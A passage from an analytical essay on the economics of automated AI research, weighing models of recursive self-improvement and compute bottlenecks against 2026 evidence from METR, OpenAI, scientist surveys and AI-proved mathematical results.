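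Even perfect ranking gives only 200 successes a year, although 10,000 of the million proposals would work. If people knew the ranking was perfect, they could skip the tests. But they would need many tests to find out how far to trust it, and a drug regulator would presumably still want trials.

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the stages to get the productivity of the whole, so a gain in one stage raises output by the same factor. But a stage's productivity can have a ceiling, which limits the possible gain. For example, once every design passes its test, better design can't increase the number of successes.

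### When AI supplies the researchers

In the TAP equation, new components create more combinations, which lead to more components. Automated research has a different feedback loop, in which better AI supplies more research effort, which leads to still better AI. This loop doesn't need combinations and is closer to Kremer's population model, with AI systems in place of people.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, and let R be the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a standard equation for research. Leaving out computing power for now, it is, apart from a constant,

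dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how the difficulty of research changes as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

The top of the fraction is research effort and the bottom is the rising difficulty of finding improvements, for φ below 1. While people do the research, R does not depend on A, and growth slows unless companies hire more of them. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A and the growth rate becomes A^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ). It rises as A rises if

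λ > 1 − φ, or equivalently λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1

Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, r. The table shows how much r matters. In each case λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Blow-up |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 57 months | never |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | never |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | after 9.2 years |
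| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 0.6 months | after 3.6 years |

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive a similar condition for a whole economy. Once machines do all the research, new ideas arrive at the rate K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines and other capital. This corresponds to λ = 1, so the model blows up if φ is above zero. The economy must build the machines from its own output, which takes time but does not change the condition.

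This blow-up differs from a milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises forever but output is finite at every date. The milder explosion can happen if machines take over the production of goods while technology improves at a steady percentage rate.

Aghion and colleagues doubt that φ is above zero, because innovation seems to be getting harder. AI might lighten the burden of knowledge by understanding far more of what is already known than any person can. But if good ideas are running out, AIs doing research would face the same shortage.

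### Estimating the returns to research

If A has grown at a steady rate, research effort and difficulty must have offset each other, so r equals the continuous growth rate of A divided by the continuous growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses these two growth rates to measure the returns to research.

Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. For Moore's law, the same division gives an r of about 5, because chip density has grown by about 35% a year and the number of researchers by about 7%. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has had to grow by about 5% a year to sustain 2% growth, so r is about 0.4. The high r for chips did not cause an explosion by itself, because denser chips did not replace the people who designed them.

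*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the efficiency of AI software improves three- to tenfold a year and that staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year. If staff were the only input, r could be anywhere from 1 to 3.3. But research also uses computing power, and if that has grown faster than staff, these values of r are too high.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. It combines several estimates to conclude that this efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that growth rate by that of OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, gives an r of about 1.1. This estimate leaves out any gain from AI researchers becoming more capable.

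Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. Most of these estimates favour acceleration, but several are close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion. An r above 1 today could also fall later if researchers have made the easier improvements first.

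### Whether chips set the limit

The calculation so far assumes that researchers need only their own time, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. Without more chips, each AI researcher would have roughly a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as a human researcher has now.

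How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. If every improvement needs its own experiment and the chips can run only 100 experiments at a time, a million researchers achieve no more than the number needed to keep those 100 running. But if more thought helps researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, adding researchers still helps.

Whitfill and Wu find that explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1, as before, if researchers and computing power are good substitutes, but φ > 1 if they are complements. Under the second condition, improvements get easier to find as software gets better, and even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

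They estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power from how four AI companies divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured total computing power for research, and −0.10 when they measured the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

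The second measure reflects a reasonable worry that ideas which work in small models may fail in large ones. If so, each useful experiment needs more chips as models grow. But the data are a poor test of this, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments never changed in their data, so they could not observe how companies respond when it does.

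Companies might get around the limit by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain of this kind would speed up research, but to change the condition for an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

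### The slowest step and the cheapest test

Computing power is one example of a general problem in which the slowest essential step holds back all the others. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War without speeding up economic growth. Power stations have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become.

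Agrawal and colleagues report Charles Jones's estimate that, if cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy, having AI do all of it instantly and for free would raise output by only 50%. Similarly, cutting one hour from a three-hour job lets people do three jobs in the time that two used to take. In a related model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation speeds up growth so gradually that output is only 4% higher after 20 years than under constant growth, and 19% higher after 40.

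These figures describe the whole economy, so they do not rule out much faster progress in AI research, which is mostly digital. But AI research has slow steps too, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could shorten the wait by training more efficiently or by improving a model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much time this would save. Chan and colleagues also cite a study which found that even if some tasks were hard to automate, automation could still lead to an explosion if it spread fast enough through both software and hardware research.

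The best reply to the argument about testing is that some tests already take little time and effort. Software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, and programmers can run new code in seconds. Chan and colleagues contrast this fast feedback with biology, where experiments can be slow, noisy or expensive. Simulation can replace some physical tests, but detailed simulations of molecules can take too much computation to run on every candidate. Agrawal and colleagues describe chemists using machine learning to decide which molecules to simulate.

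Tests that are easy to run also leave some questions open. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether the theorem is useful. A drug can bind perfectly to its target in simulation and still harm patients for reasons the simulation leaves out.

Where fast tests are enough, people can keep up with the growing number of combinations for longer. At a million tests a day, trying every pair from a stock of 10,000 components would take 50 days, but trying every set of three would take about 456 years.

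## What the evidence on AI-assisted research shows so far

AI research is a good place to look for these effects because people can do most of it on computers and AI companies keep detailed records. Measurements published in autumn 2026 suggest that AI was producing a real speed-up in research at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies. But the published figures mostly track benchmark scores, experiments and hours of work, and none of them measures the number of new ideas, which is what the combinatorial models describe.

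### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

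Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR estimates "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

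METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If we apply that share to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, though it thinks other factors besides AI helped in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

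Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would be the most useful finding for judging whether testing limits growth, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

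### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Models improve because companies use more training compute and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply three times as much progress as before to double the total.

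Finding better algorithms also takes experiments. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, and computing power has not increased beyond its earlier trend, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in algorithmic progress, which implies four to nine times as much work. She then raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the new pace.

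Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is close but isn't strong confirmation. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026, it considered the results weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such things.

Cotra's calculation depends heavily on the computing power available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. He uses a formula in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

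(researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The table uses this formula to show what it would take to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times faster.

| Computing power for experiments, relative to trend | Researchers' work, relative to trend |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 |

Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once we count the extra computing power. This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips. But if Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could fairly credit AI with part of the gain from the extra computing power too.

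In the combinatorial models, computing power for experiments is testing capacity, so the need to expand it matters more than the cause of the expansion. If Tadepalli is right, the company needed to buy more chips to achieve much of its acceleration, and the speed-up can't compound through software alone unless algorithms improve fast enough to make up for a lack of additional chips.

### More experiments at OpenAI

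OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) has more direct evidence about testing. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so it can't attribute the whole increase to AI.

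Researchers still decided which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the AI agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder tasks in writing code that serves models to users. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. If those were mostly open-ended work, the success rates are too high for research as a whole.

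New security rules in August gave further evidence that OpenAI has more experiments to run than its computing power allows. The rules restricted work on its Astra models, and over the following week the computing power that researchers used for Astra in one type of training fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. Those experiments may have been less valuable, since researchers would otherwise presumably have run them first.

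None of these figures shows how often an experiment led to an improvement. According to a comment on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, some teams may be using AI to test more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how the number of tests could rise much faster than the number of discoveries.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

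Outside AI companies, testing hypotheses often requires laboratory work. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on a sample of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

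This is what we would expect if AI mostly lengthens the queue. But the queue can grow even while testing speeds up. A scientist who thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight adds two to the queue. If AI raises these numbers to 15 and ten, the queue grows by five a month even though the scientist is testing a quarter more. The survey also doesn't measure whether the extra hypotheses are any good, and a queue of weak ones matters little.

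Other findings support the idea that the limit has moved towards testing. Scientists in the same study wanted more help verifying AI's output. Hall stresses in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. But these are mostly scientists' impressions, and a record of experiments started and finished in each laboratory would be better evidence.

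### Whether everyone tries the same things

The number of tests also overstates progress if people test the same combinations. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. For specific research questions, they usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to criticize or refine it.

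If 1,000 scientists each choose one of 10,000 ideas at random, they will test about 950 different ideas. If half of them instead choose from the same list of 100 AI suggestions, the total falls to about 580. The suggestions would have to be nearly five times as promising as the average idea to make up for the duplication. They might well be, and better prediction is the main reason to ask AI. The effect on variety depends on how much the scientists' lists overlap, which Liao and colleagues do not report among their main findings.

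*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. Most of the papers predate today's chatbots, so something else must have caused the narrowing, most likely that AI works best where data is already plentiful. The 5% contraction is small next to the threefold difference in output, though the more productive scientists may simply have adopted AI sooner.

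Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude, suggests that the same pull continues. According to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest.

AI models may also lack originality. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The theory holds that everything new comes from old parts, so reusing ideas is not a serious weakness, but relying on the first attempt is, because it means trying only one combination.

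METR found something similar when it updated its measurements of AI abilities in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models did much better at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

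### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of easy testing, because a wrong attempt at a proof in a computer-checkable language such as Lean wastes only computing time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of work if all of them worked the whole time. In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to approximate solutions to optimisation problems.

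The evidence is mixed on whether these results came from recombination. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Scott Aaronson cites in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), said that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction. Her comment doesn't settle how much of that construction is built from familiar parts. In the Navier–Stokes case, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up a method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the key component was a recent human idea.

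It is easier to see how one proof can lead to others. For two decades, computer scientists had been proving theorems of the form "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, this problem is hard to approximate". The proof of the conjecture removed this condition from all of them at once. As in the TAP equation, one new component combined with many existing ones, but people had prepared these combinations in advance, and they can produce this gain only once. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force, but we can't infer that the September proof made this possible, since Buckmaster was already working on the problem before that proof came out.

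Mathematicians had also chosen these problems long before and stated them precisely. The conjectures played much the same role as the list of goals in Arthur and Polak's simulation of logic circuits. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can search an enormous space when the goal is clear and answers are easy to check, but weaker evidence that it can keep finding new goals worth reaching, which an explosion of useful knowledge would also require.

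Lean files could eventually provide the missing data, because they record which earlier theorems each proof uses. Researchers could count the later theorems that build on AI-proved ones, as Valverde did for patents, and see whether new theorems are used in later proofs more or less often as the total number of theorems grows.

### Programs built from stored programs

Some AI systems store their successful programs and build on them, which makes them more like the circuit simulation. The best known is *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads some of the programs found so far and proposes changes to one of them. Software then runs and scores the result, and promising programs go into a database for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method for such matrices,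 which dated from 1969.

The model sees several earlier programs at once, so it can combine their ideas. But all of them are attempts at the same problem, and once the score can't rise further there is nothing left to find. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, which shortened training by 1%. In this case an invention improved the system that produced it, but halving the training time would take about 70 reductions of that size.

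*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The agents' score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. Each new agent was a modified version of one earlier agent, and in the TAP equation, development from a single predecessor gives exponential growth at most.

Combination plays a larger part in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), where a language model plays Minecraft. It writes a short program for each skill it learns, and later programs can call earlier ones. Voyager obtained 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, whereas a version without the skill library tended to stall in the later stages. This is good evidence that reusing skills keeps discovery going. The experiment can't test for a combinatorial explosion, because the game has a fixed list of items and each round allows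 only a little testing.

### The TAP equation applied to AI

Marin (2025) applies the TAP equation directly to AI in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*. Emergent capabilities are ones that small models lack and larger models seem to acquire suddenly. Marin adds resource limits to the equation and argues, from experiments with three language models, that capabilities appear in distinct jumps as a model explores what is adjacent to its existing abilities.

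A sudden jump in a model's test score is weak evidence for Marin's theory, because the scoring method can create one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time scores 11%. At 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill has improved smoothly, with no combination of abilities. Testing Marin's theory would require a way to count a model's abilities, and it is hard to say whether adding two-digit and three-digit numbers is one ability or two.

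Nobody appears to have fitted the TAP equation to a record of AI progress, and METR's figures show why a fit would mean little at present. In the simplest case, growth from pairs, the growth rate is one divided by the time left before the blow-up. If the growth rate is multiplied by g over one year, the time left at the end of that year is 1 ÷ (g − 1) years. The table applies this formula to METR's estimates as if they measured such a rise.

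| Estimate | Increase in pace, g | Time left before blow-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 10 years |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 2.5 years |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 6 months |

The main estimate gives a date close to the one in Cotra's subtitle, where a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. But METR compared the average pace in two periods, and a single jump to a new steady pace would produce the same figures as smooth acceleration. The figures constrain the full equation even less, because its curve can turn upwards with almost no warning. A benchmark index also doesn't count items, so the success rate would have no clear meaning even if the equation fit perfectly.

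A fit to a company's list of experiments would be more informative. The list would need to include how many candidate improvements researchers tested each month, how many they adopted, and how many of those became parts of later improvements. It would then be possible to check directly whether the success rate holds steady as the stock of improvements grows. OpenAI has published the trend in experiments per researcher but not the share that succeeded, and the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw at Anthropic remain redacted.
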